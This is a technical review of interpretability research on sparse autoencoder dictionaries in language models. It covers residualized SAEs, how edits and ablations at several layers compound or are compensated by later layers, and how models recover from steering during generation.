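Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, studied what happens when dictionaries at several layers act in the same forward pass. Ordinary residual-stream dictionaries at different layers encode much of the same information, since the stream carries it forward. Poduval and colleagues remove the predictable part before training. They select several layers and fit an affine map, meaning a matrix $A_m$ and a constant vector $c_m$, from each selected layer to the next. The later dictionary then trains on the residual,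 the part that the map fails to predict:

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m).$$

The result is called a residualized SAE, or ReSAE. The first selected layer has no predecessor, so its dictionary is trained on the activation minus its average. Each dictionary is a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on 500 million tokens, while the maps needed only 500,000 tokens.

To use these dictionaries while the model runs, they attach a hook at each selected layer, which reads the arriving activation and writes a new one in its place. Let $\tilde h_m$ be the activation that arrives, $\hat h_m$ the one that the hook writes, and $p_m = A_{m-1}\hat h_{m-1} + c_{m-1}$ the prediction from the previous hook's output. The hook computes

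$$u_m = S_m(\tilde h_m - p_m), \qquad \hat h_m = p_m + S_m^{-1}\,\hat z_m(u_m),$$

where $\hat z_m(u_m)$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $u_m$, and the number $S_m$ rescales residuals to a standard size.

A one-dimensional example shows how the ReSAE differs from an ordinary SAE. Suppose the map multiplies by 0.9 and the clean activations at the two hooks are 10 and 12, so the residual is 12 − 9 = 3. If the first hook writes 8 instead of 10 and the layers between still add 3 to the map's prediction, the activation arriving at the second hook is 7.2 + 3 = 10.2. An ordinary SAE would have to encode 10.2, which the unmodified model would not have produced here. The ReSAE subtracts the predicted 7.2 and encodes 3, as in the clean run. The activation is still 1.8 below its clean value, but this no longer changes the second encoder's input.

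Substituting one hook equation into the other also shows where new error enters:

$$\tilde h_m - \hat h_m = S_m^{-1}\big(u_m - \hat z_m(u_m)\big).$$

The predictable part passes through without being encoded again, so the hook adds only the error in reconstructing the residual. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the whole activation at every selected layer and can lose some of it each time.

These equations imply that clamps on ReSAE latents would accumulate like additions, though Poduval and colleagues did not test this. Suppose an edit adds 10 units at one selected layer and the map correctly predicts that 9 will reach the next selected layer. The ReSAE subtracts those 9 units, so a matching latent there is still 0. Clamping it to 10 (ignoring the rescaling) adds all 10 units, for a total of 19.

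### Replacing activations at several layers

Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs under two kinds of replacement. In teacher-forced replacement, every SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run. In sequential replacement, all hooks act in order within one run, so later SAEs receive activations that earlier replacements have changed. Sequential replacement more closely resembles editing several layers at once.

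The experiments in Pythia-1.4B used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and varied the number of active latents, $k$, from 40 to 320. Ordinary SAEs explained more of the activations' variance at every setting (82.3% to 90.2%, compared with 78.0% to 86.4% for ReSAEs). But under teacher forcing, ReSAEs always came closer to the intact model's loss of 2.260, reaching 2.398 at $k = 320$. Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs use less capacity on information the model only carries forward and more on information the next layers compute with. ReSAE decoder directions were also less similar to one another, with an average highest cosine similarity of 0.189 at $k = 80$, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

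A less interesting explanation for part of the teacher-forced result is that a ReSAE can use more latents than an ordinary SAE to build the final reconstruction, even though the comparison holds $k$ constant at each layer. Each hook overwrites the whole residual stream, so the layers after the last hook receive only the last reconstruction. An ordinary SAE builds that reconstruction from the $k$ latents active at one layer, while a ReSAE builds it through the chain of maps, using up to $k$ latents from each of the four layers.

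In sequential replacement, ordinary SAEs did better than ReSAEs at the lowest values of $k$, but ReSAEs did better at $k = 160$ and $k = 320$. Poduval and colleagues suggest that with too few active latents, a ReSAE misses part of the residual, and the chain of maps cannot recover it.

They repeated the comparison in Gemma 2 9B with $k = 160$ and three sets of layers, spaced four, six or eight apart between layers 2 and 26. ReSAEs were better at every spacing.

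| Replacement in Gemma 2 9B | Loss added |
|---|---|
| ReSAE, teacher-forced | 0.026 to 0.058 |
| ReSAE, sequential | 0.743 to 1.093 |
| Ordinary SAE, sequential | 1.591 to 2.371 |

ReSAEs roughly halved the increase in loss from sequential replacement, but the remaining increase was still severe. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, an increase of 0.743 multiplies perplexity by about 2.1, and an increase of 2.371 by nearly 11. Teacher forcing adds little loss, so most of the increase with ReSAEs arises only when the hooks act in sequence.

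### Overinteraction

To test whether the damage from separate replacements adds up, Poduval and colleagues define overinteraction. Let $\Delta_S$ be the loss added by replacing all layers in a set $S$ together, and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ the loss added by replacing layer $\ell$ alone. Then

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}.$$

If replacing each of four layers alone adds 1 to the loss, and replacing all four together adds 2.5, the overinteraction is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. A value of zero means the effects add exactly.

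In Pythia, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially at low $k$, meaning that the joint replacement did much less damage than the separate ones would suggest. One likely reason is that information already lost in the reconstruction at layer 6 cannot be lost again at layer 12. The loss can also level off once the model has little context left to lose. A negative value means that single-layer results are a poor guide to the joint result, but it is not a fault in itself.

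Overinteraction was much closer to zero for ReSAEs from $k = 80$ upward. This makes their joint effect more predictable, but not necessarily smaller. Overinteraction also shrinks whenever the individual losses shrink, so some of the improvement may come from better single-layer replacements rather than less interaction between layers. Dividing overinteraction by the sum of the individual losses would help separate these two explanations.

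When several layers hold copies of the same feature, editing them together can have a larger effect than the sum of the separate edits, because ablating one copy may leave the output unchanged while ablating them all changes it. Laptev and colleagues usually had to ablate every active predecessor before a later latent switched off. The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum, if the edits remove the same copy twice.

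These loss figures come from replacing whole activations without editing any latents. An edit that keeps the error term avoids most of this damage, but the encoders at later layers still receive activations that earlier edits have changed.

### Ablating latents at several layers

Poduval and colleagues also ablated selected latents, which gives more information about edits than replacement does. They used two classifier tests that Gupte and colleagues had applied to pruned models: spurious correlation removal, which ablates latents tied to a misleading cue, and targeted probe perturbation, which ablates latents tied to one class. Higher scores are better in both.

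They tried two ablation budgets: the top $n$ latents across all selected layers combined, and the top $n$ at each layer, which comes to $4n$ latents in Pythia. The table gives the scores for spurious correlation removal in Pythia, averaged over tasks and values of $n$.

| $k$ | Ordinary SAE, $n$ in total | Ordinary SAE, $n$ per layer | ReSAE, $n$ in total | ReSAE, $n$ per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
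| 40 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.032 | −0.012 |
| 80 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.002 | −0.040 |
| 160 | 0.035 | −0.013 | −0.022 | −0.124 |
| 320 | 0.011 | −0.043 | −0.007 | −0.077 |

Ablating latents at every layer lowered the score in all eight comparisons and usually made it negative. ReSAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs at every $k$ under both budgets, even though they compose more predictably under replacement. Poduval and colleagues conclude that jointly ablating ReSAE latents can remove useful information along with the misleading cue.

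Targeted probe perturbation gave the opposite result. In Gemma 2 9B with seven selected layers, ablating $n$ latents per layer instead of $n$ in total raised the score from 0.121 to 0.220 with ordinary SAEs and from 0.118 to 0.252 with ReSAEs. So ablating seven times as many latents roughly doubled the effect. Overlap between layers would produce such diminishing returns, but so would selecting the strongest latents first.

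Both tests change the number of layers and the number of ablated latents at the same time. To find out whether the ablations add up, Poduval and colleagues would have to ablate each layer's latents separately, then all of them together, and calculate overinteraction from the changes in the classifier's score.

### A vision model that got worse with each added layer

An experiment on images shows how quickly a repeated edit can become harmful. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steered CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text labels. They edited the vector that summarises the image, using a TopK dictionary. Instead of choosing one latent, they amplified all the active ones:

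$$x' = x + \lambda(\gamma - 1)\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is the amplification and $\lambda$ the strength of the edit. They then rescaled $x'$ to the original length of $x$.

Without steering, the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP classified 63.96% of images correctly on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 categories. Steering the last layer raised accuracy, but each earlier layer added to the intervention lowered it.

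| Layers steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.96% |
| 12 | 68.08% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.72% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.36% |

Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the decline to disturbances that compound as they pass forward. This is plausible because, as they show, their edit multiplies the difference between the image's vector and the average vector by $1 + \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, apart from reconstruction error. The best settings for CIFAR-100 in the related ViT-B/32 model were $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, which give a factor of about 2. At that rate, if 90% of the difference survived from one edited layer to the next, an initial difference of 10 would grow to 20, 36 and 64.8 over three edited layers. Additive edits build up more slowly because their size does not depend on the current value. Rescaling the vector keeps its length fixed, but the difference still makes up a growing share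 of it.

The experiment shows that editing more layers is not always better, but it does not show why. Chatzoudis and colleagues do not report steering layer 10 or 11 alone, so those layers may be poor places to edit. They also do not report lowering the strength as they added layers.

Replacement behaved differently from amplification in the same models. In ViT-B/32, substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the image vector lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 2.85 points when done at the last layer and by 3.06 when done at every layer. On Tiny ImageNet, the losses were 20.31 and 26.08 points. In two of the six combinations of model and dataset, replacement at every layer did slightly less damage than replacement at the last layer alone. The last layer's reconstruction overwrites the image vector in both cases, and attention can restore lost information between replacements from the unedited vectors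 for individual parts of the image. By contrast, each further amplification acts on what the previous one has already enlarged.

### Training latents to predict the next layer's latents

ReSAEs remove the information that layers share. Kaneko and colleagues instead train dictionaries so that latents at one layer correspond to latents at the next. Their method, Sparse-to-Sparse, gives every layer a transcoder that encodes the residual stream entering the layer and predicts the stream leaving it.

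Training has two phases. With 64 active latents, each transcoder learns to predict the next layer's activation. Kaneko and colleagues then reduce the number to 32 and retrain the transcoders from the output back to the input. The last one learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities. For every earlier layer $t$, they pass the predicted activation through the next layer's encoder, which they keep fixed, and compare the resulting latent values $\hat z_{t+1}$ with those from the real activation, $z_{t+1}$:

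$$\mathcal{L}_t = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

This training targets the assumption in the opening example that the next layer's encoder can detect an edit. Multiplying one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder tests the match. Each entry of the product gives the change in a later latent's pre-activation per unit of an earlier latent's activation. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest connections held 54.5% of an average latent's total connection strength, compared with 23.1% for ordinary SAEs. A latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while one for local syntax gradually lost its successor. Because the training favours such connections, they are weak evidence that edits work better.

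The steering tests are more independent. For each latent, Kaneko and colleagues took the difference between its average values on two kinds of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. During generation, they added $\alpha$ times these differences to the latents at every layer. The decoded result replaced the model's activation, so they compared each steered run with an unsteered run through the same transcoders.

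To match the methods, they adjusted $\alpha$ until each one shifted the next-token probabilities by 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token. Across eight models and two tasks, sentiment and truthfulness, Sparse-to-Sparse had the largest effect in 15 of 16 cases, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12. In Gemma 2 2B, it changed the probability of positive sentiment by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.161 for ordinary SAEs and 0.193 for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. The ranking stayed the same when they matched the methods at 0.01 or 0.10 nats.

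The order of training also mattered. Retraining from input to output instead reduced the sentiment effect in Gemma to 0.185. This supports the idea that later latents should first learn what matters for the output and then serve as targets for earlier ones.

Even without steering, inserting the transcoders at every layer of GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by 6.8%, compared with 11.8% for standard transcoders. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.083 nats, less than twice the single-layer average of 0.046 and far below the 1.7 or so expected from adding up 36 separate replacements. KL divergences don't necessarily add up even when the underlying changes do, but this shortfall is in the same direction as the negative overinteraction in Pythia.

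Matching the output shift makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it hides how edits accumulate across layers, because calibration gives a smaller $\alpha$ to methods whose edits build up more. Calibrating the same method separately for one, two and all layers would reveal the build-up. As layers are added, $\alpha$ would have to fall faster if more of each edit persists into later layers.

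## Whether later layers undo an edit, pass it on or amplify it

The blocks between two edited layers affect how much of the first edit reaches the second, because they may write more or less of the edited direction than they would have without the edit.

Suppose a latent contributes 10 units of a direction, and one later block can respond. The table shows how much of the direction is present at the end if a researcher ablates the latent or adds another 10 units.

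| What the later block does | No edit | Latent ablated | 10 units added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the direction | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Opposes it, writing −0.4 for each unit that arrives | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Builds on it, writing 0.5 for each unit that arrives | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Backs it up, writing 6 only if none arrives | 10 | 6 | 20 |

With the opposing block, ablation changes the final amount by 6 units instead of 10, so the block offsets 40% of the edit. It also offsets 40% of the addition. The backup block offsets 60% of the ablation and none of the addition. Both blocks' effects count as compensation in an ablation experiment, but only the opposing block would weaken a steering edit.

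Normalisation can also change an edit's effect, even if no later block changes its output. If an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, the final RMSNorm divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

Most of the evidence on how later layers respond to an edit comes from whole layers, attention heads and neurons. For dictionary latents, Laptev and colleagues' experiments include one example of a block building on what it receives. When they ablated a latent's predecessor in the residual stream, the same latent's predecessor in the block's output often switched off too.

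### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with its output on a different prompt. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with the total effect of replacing it. (A logit is the score that a model converts into a token's probability.)

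In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, and these lowered it less after the ablation.

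The relationship was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream change. The 92% measures how consistent the response was across prompts, not how much of the answer it restored. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less, and hardly any came from attention layers taking over. So the most regular compensation in the study looks more like the table's opposing block than its backup block, despite the name.

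The results also depended on the layer's depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect on the answer. Near the output, few later layers remained to respond to an ablation. Ablating a middle layer is therefore the most likely to understate how much a component normally contributes. But McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layer outputs and left open whether individual features show the same effect.

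### Normalisation and anti-erasure

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured repair as the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3.

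Models from several families compensated for the removal of many of their later-layer attention heads on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. This repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the factor that the normalisation divides by in the intact model, and $S'$ the factor after the ablation. If no later block responds, the logit changes by

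$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the stream's length has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

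Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M that shows repair through normalisation well. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the normalisation factor on every token they examined, and replacing it with an output from other text reduced the factor on 91% of tokens. Averaged over many layers, repair through normalisation came to around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap some extreme ratios.

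Ablating a latent also sets a value to zero, but one latent may be only a small part of the stream. Suppose a latent supplies 15 units to a stream of length 188, the typical length at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. If nothing else in the stream points along its decoder direction, ablating it gives $S/S' \approx 1.003$, which would restore about 0.05 to a logit of 15. A strong clamp has a larger, opposite effect. Adding 188 units at right angles to the same stream makes it 41% longer, which reduces the influence of everything else on the output by 29%. Researchers can remove this effect from a measurement by holding the normalisation factor at its value from the unedited run.

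The rest of the repair came from later heads and MLP blocks. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they traced much of it to small sets of neurons. In over 40% of instances, a single neuron among the 11,008 in Llama-7B's last MLP block offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect.

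The neurons that offset an edit differed between prompts, so they are hard to predict. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also added three times the output of a GPT-2 Medium head to that head's own input, and its direct effect fell. Some other heads contributed more when they received extra copies of their own output. So components of the same kind can either oppose or amplify an addition. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

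### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* later proposed that the components that seem to repair an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition.

An ordinary ablation cannot test whether a component opposes in proportion to its input or switches on when the input disappears, because it compares only two points, with and without the ablated component. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

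In one study, four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the attribute they asserted. For example, one might place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other in Rome. The verdict margin was the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the combined margin on the two statements in a pair.

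Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on one statement and $a'$ its value on the partner statement. Write $m$ for their midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$ for their difference. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, it sits midway between its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At −1, it takes the value it has on the other statement. The table shows why setting a neuron to zero can amount to different interventions.

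| Value on this statement | Value on the partner | Dose from setting the neuron to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | −7 |

The same operation removes the contrast in the first row, reverses it in the third, and in the fourth reverses it far more strongly than would occur naturally. Replacing the value with an average over many statements gives a mean dose near 0, but the dose still varies from pair to pair. Some of the noise in earlier ablation studies may therefore come from uncontrolled doses.

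### Counterweights and relays

To measure how a later component responds, the researchers used two interventions, one inside the other:

1. They set the core to a dose $\lambda$ and recorded the verdict margin.
2. In this dosed model, they also replaced the later component's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core has received the same dose. They recorded the margin again.

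The component's contribution, $E$, is the first margin minus the second. It is positive when the component supports the original verdict and negative when it opposes it. The core has the same dose in both steps, so $E$ excludes the core's own effect on the margin.

Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution of component $r$ followed an approximately straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

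The gain $\gamma_r$ gives the strength and sign of the component's response to the core. The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and it takes one value for true statements and another for false ones. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

The table shows one counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B, a last-layer neuron that suppresses the word "false". The contributions are for true statements. The line is based on only three measurements, at +1, 0 and −1.

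| Dose | Measured contribution | Contribution on the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (unchanged) | −2.86 | −2.94 |
| −1 (full swap) | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| −3 | +2.93 | +1.71 |
| −5 | +3.95 | +4.03 |
| −7 | +4.08 | +6.35 |

In the unedited model, this neuron lowers the margin by almost 3. On the fitted line, it lowers the margin by only about 1.8 when the dose removes the core's contrast. In an ablation study, this difference of about 1.2 would count as repair, although the neuron has only responded less strongly to a smaller input. At larger doses, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so the neuron's opposition to the core supports the original verdict.

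Of the 81 later components tested across the four models, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays does not describe the models as a whole.

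The researchers then measured the response at doses of +½ and −½, which they had not used for the fit. The fitted lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. This is good evidence that the response is gradual but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear, because the new doses lay between the old ones and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new responses better than the fitted line did. Past a full swap, most responses departed from the line and eventually levelled off, so the law covers only doses between −1 and +1.

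A test on GPT-2 Small, using the John and Mary task that Kissane and colleagues studied with attention latents, connects this account to the older idea of backup. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and earlier work had classified five of them as backups. One head outside the seven had a curved response because it received the core's signal largely through another head. When the researchers also controlled that other head, the response became nearly straight. A later component's response can therefore depend on what happens to the components between it and the edit.

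### Renormalisation and joint doses

The final normalisation cannot explain these responses, because it multiplies all contributions by the same positive factor and so cannot change the sign of a component's contribution. For three prominent counterweights in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution.

This does not contradict the figure of around 30% from Rushing and Nanda. They removed a head's output, which tends to shorten the stream. The dose experiments replaced the core's value with one typical of the opposite verdict, which need not shorten the stream, and larger doses often lengthened it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* states that its limit does not apply to deletions. The size of the normalisation effect therefore has to be measured separately for a latent set to zero.

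Three of the models had two core neurons, in different layers. Dosing both produced a larger average response from the opposing components than dosing either one alone. In Mistral, the joint response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses at the smaller doses. The researchers attribute the excess to the free core neuron, which still carries part of the signal when only the other is dosed. Gemma did not show this excess. At a full swap, its average joint response was 0.43, just short of the sum of the separate responses, 0.34 and 0.13. Compensation for an edit at two layers may therefore be larger or smaller than single-layer experiments suggest.

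### What the dose law would mean for SAE latents

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests MLP neurons, attention heads, single output channels of heads, and singular directions (the main axes of a weight matrix). It does not test SAE latents, so applying its law to them is an inference, but a reasonable one. Editing a latent adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, as changing a neuron does. Later blocks receive only the changed stream, so the same change has the same effect on them whether it came from a neuron or a latent.

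The size of a component's gain was also partly predictable from the weights. It was larger where the vector written by the core aligned more closely with the vectors through which the later component reads the stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. A researcher could calculate the same alignment for a decoder direction. This would suggest which later components respond most strongly, but not whether they oppose or reinforce the edit.

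There is a difficulty with the range of doses. Latents with any of the activation functions described earlier have values of zero or more. If a latent has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, ablating it gives the dose

$$\lambda(0) = \frac{a + a'}{a' - a}.$$

When latent values cannot be negative, the dose is never strictly between −1 and +1. If the latent is active only on the prompt where the researcher ablates it, the dose is exactly −1, at the edge of the range where the law holds. If the latent is active on both prompts, the dose is outside that range.

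Strong clamps give much more extreme doses. Suppose a latent is inactive on the current prompt and has a value of 4 on the partner. Clamping it to 40 gives a dose of −19, whereas the response of the neuron in the table had already levelled off by −7. If later components respond to latents in the same way, they would offset a smaller share of a strong clamp than of a weak one. This could be one reason Templeton and colleagues needed values well beyond the normal maximum, but nobody appears to have tested it on latents.

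The law also affects Saadatinia and colleagues' argument for editing several layers, which is that further edits can prevent later layers from moving the stream back. If later layers offset a fixed 40% of an edit, raising a single edit from 10 units to about 16.7 would leave the intended 10. Compensation would then be a reason to choose a higher strength, but not in itself a reason to edit again. If a backup mechanism compensated for an ablation, however, the researcher would have to ablate the backup too, because an ablation cannot remove more than the latent's current value.

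### Small perturbations along decoder directions

Sensitivity studies give more direct evidence about SAE latents. Lee and Heimersheim (2024, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*) added vectors of different lengths to the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and measured the change in its next-token predictions. The SAE directions they added belonged to latents that were inactive in the text, so the experiment resembles steering with a new concept.

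Decoder directions changed the output more than completely random directions did, but this is a weak baseline because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore also compared decoder directions with differences between random vectors that had the same overall pattern of variation as real activations. Decoder directions had larger effects than this second baseline for some dictionaries and smaller effects for others. Directions from dictionaries with fewer active latents per token had more effect. Dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output did not produce more influential directions than ordinary ones.

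An edit's effect can thus depend on the dictionary's training, even when the edit's site, layer and length are the same. A comparison of sites would need dictionaries of similar sparsity, because the effects of different sparsity could otherwise look like differences between the sites.

Lee and Heimersheim also cite a finding by Jack Lindsey that ablating a feature has a much greater effect than doubling it. Both edits change the latent's value by the same amount, so a proportional response would be equally large in both cases. The asymmetry suggests that the response levels off when the feature is already strong. It does not show that later layers remove the extra amount, because output probabilities can level off by themselves once the model is nearly certain of a token.

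In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activation after layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured the change at layer 40. Small rotations had almost no effect there. The range of disturbances that have so little effect is called an activation plateau, and earlier work had found that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the disturbance and the measurement.

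They then compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which the pure directions push the response past a set threshold. For a mixture with mixing angle $\varphi$, they fitted the corresponding angle $\alpha$ with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

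If $p = 2$, a mixture crosses the threshold as easily as the pure directions, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each pure direction. If $p$ is above 2, the model is less sensitive to the mixture. The average $p$ was 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47) for the decoder directions of 33 highly active latents, compared with 2.03 for random directions and 2.42 for directions built by subtracting average activations on contrasting prompts.

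The model is therefore only slightly more sensitive to decoder directions than to mixtures of them. With $p = 2.28$ and two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture has to be only about 4% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the exponent would be higher for the model's true features, which decoder directions only approximate. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features.

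One possible explanation for the results is error correction, in which a model suppresses small, meaningless disturbances but still responds to real features. The plateaus could also reflect general robustness, or a tendency to move unusual activations back towards typical ones.

A plateau shows that later layers did not amplify the disturbance much, but it doesn't prove that they removed it. Activation norms usually grow with depth, so a small vector from layer 2 could survive unchanged and still look negligible at layer 40. To tell whether later layers removed the vector or passed it on, researchers would have to measure how much of its original direction remains at each layer.

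If later layers do remove small disturbances, then when an edit is spread over many layers, each small edit might disappear before the next one could add to it, a risk that the earlier comparisons left out. This cannot have happened to every edit in CorrSteer, whose small additions across Gemma's layers raised refusals sharply. The SAE result also comes from one early layer of one model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that exponents for contrastive directions stayed above 2 when they started from layers 5, 10 and 20, but they did not repeat this check with SAE directions.

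### Recovery while the model is writing

The responses described so far all occur within one forward pass. During generation, a model can also correct its output based on the tokens it has already produced. McKenzie and colleagues studied this recovery, which they call endogenous steering resistance, by applying a constant SAE edit that pushed answers towards an irrelevant topic.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the edit promoted a latent for body positions. It first discussed standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law in optics, so the edit continued to affect the text.

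The main measure counts only answers in which the model explicitly starts again and scores higher on its last attempt than on its first. This happened in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B and in less than 1% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Model size may explain the difference, but the large model was also trained differently from the others, and the measure misses answers that return to the question without an explicit restart. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate, 3.6%, so the behaviour is not specific to SAE directions.

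This recovery differs from compensation because the edit remains in place at every token. Even if later layers pass the edit on in full, the model could still correct itself after reading its own off-topic words. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of steered answers to the same model without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in the matched comparison. About 95% of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger an attempt, even if the model doesn't detect the edit in its activations.

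It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after it corrects itself. McKenzie and colleagues used 447 successful recoveries to compare the relevance of three kinds of steered text. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7, text that followed a clean, on-topic opening scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic words explain roughly half of the improvement.

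The other half may be overstated, because the 447 recoveries were by definition cases in which the last attempt scored higher than the first, while the text after the clean openings was not selected this way. Some of the difference could come from this selection. A fairer comparison would generate several new continuations after each correction and include the failures.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for latents involved in the restarts. They found 26 that responded differently to answers paired with their own questions than to answers shuffled among the questions. Ablating these latents (setting them to zero) during steering reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents with similar activity produced no reduction. On 20 new prompts, ablating the 26 latents reduced recoveries by 30% to 45%.

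About half of the latents were more active on matching answers than on shuffled ones. They do not appear to help offset the edit within the forward pass, since ablating them left the average score of first attempts about the same (26.3 before and 27.4 after). If they did help offset it, ablating them should have let the edit pull first attempts further off topic.

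## How TopK and JumpReLU affect an edit and its measurement

Researchers often judge how an edit affected later layers by checking which latents are active afterwards. Laptev and colleagues, for example, ablated a latent's predecessors and counted how many target latents switched off. Such a count requires re-encoding, or passing the changed activation through an SAE encoder. The encoder's last step is an activation function such as TopK or JumpReLU, which can make a small change look like a complete one or hide a change altogether. The activation function has much less effect on the edit itself.

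### The edit comes after the activation function

In an edit that keeps the error term, the encoder runs on the unedited activation. The activation function sets the weaker latents to zero before the researcher changes a latent, so it doesn't act on the changed value. If a TopK dictionary keeps 64 latents and the researcher clamps a 65th, the decoder uses all 65. If the researcher raises a JumpReLU latent from 0 to 1, the full increase reaches the model even if the latent's threshold is 3.

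The effects of ablating and clamping depend on the latent's old value $v$, which the activation function determines. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 3. If its pre-activation is 3.2, ablating it removes 3.2 units and clamping it to 10 adds 6.8. If its pre-activation is 2.8, its value is 0, so ablating it removes nothing and clamping it to 10 adds 10. Adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction has the same effect on the activation in both cases.

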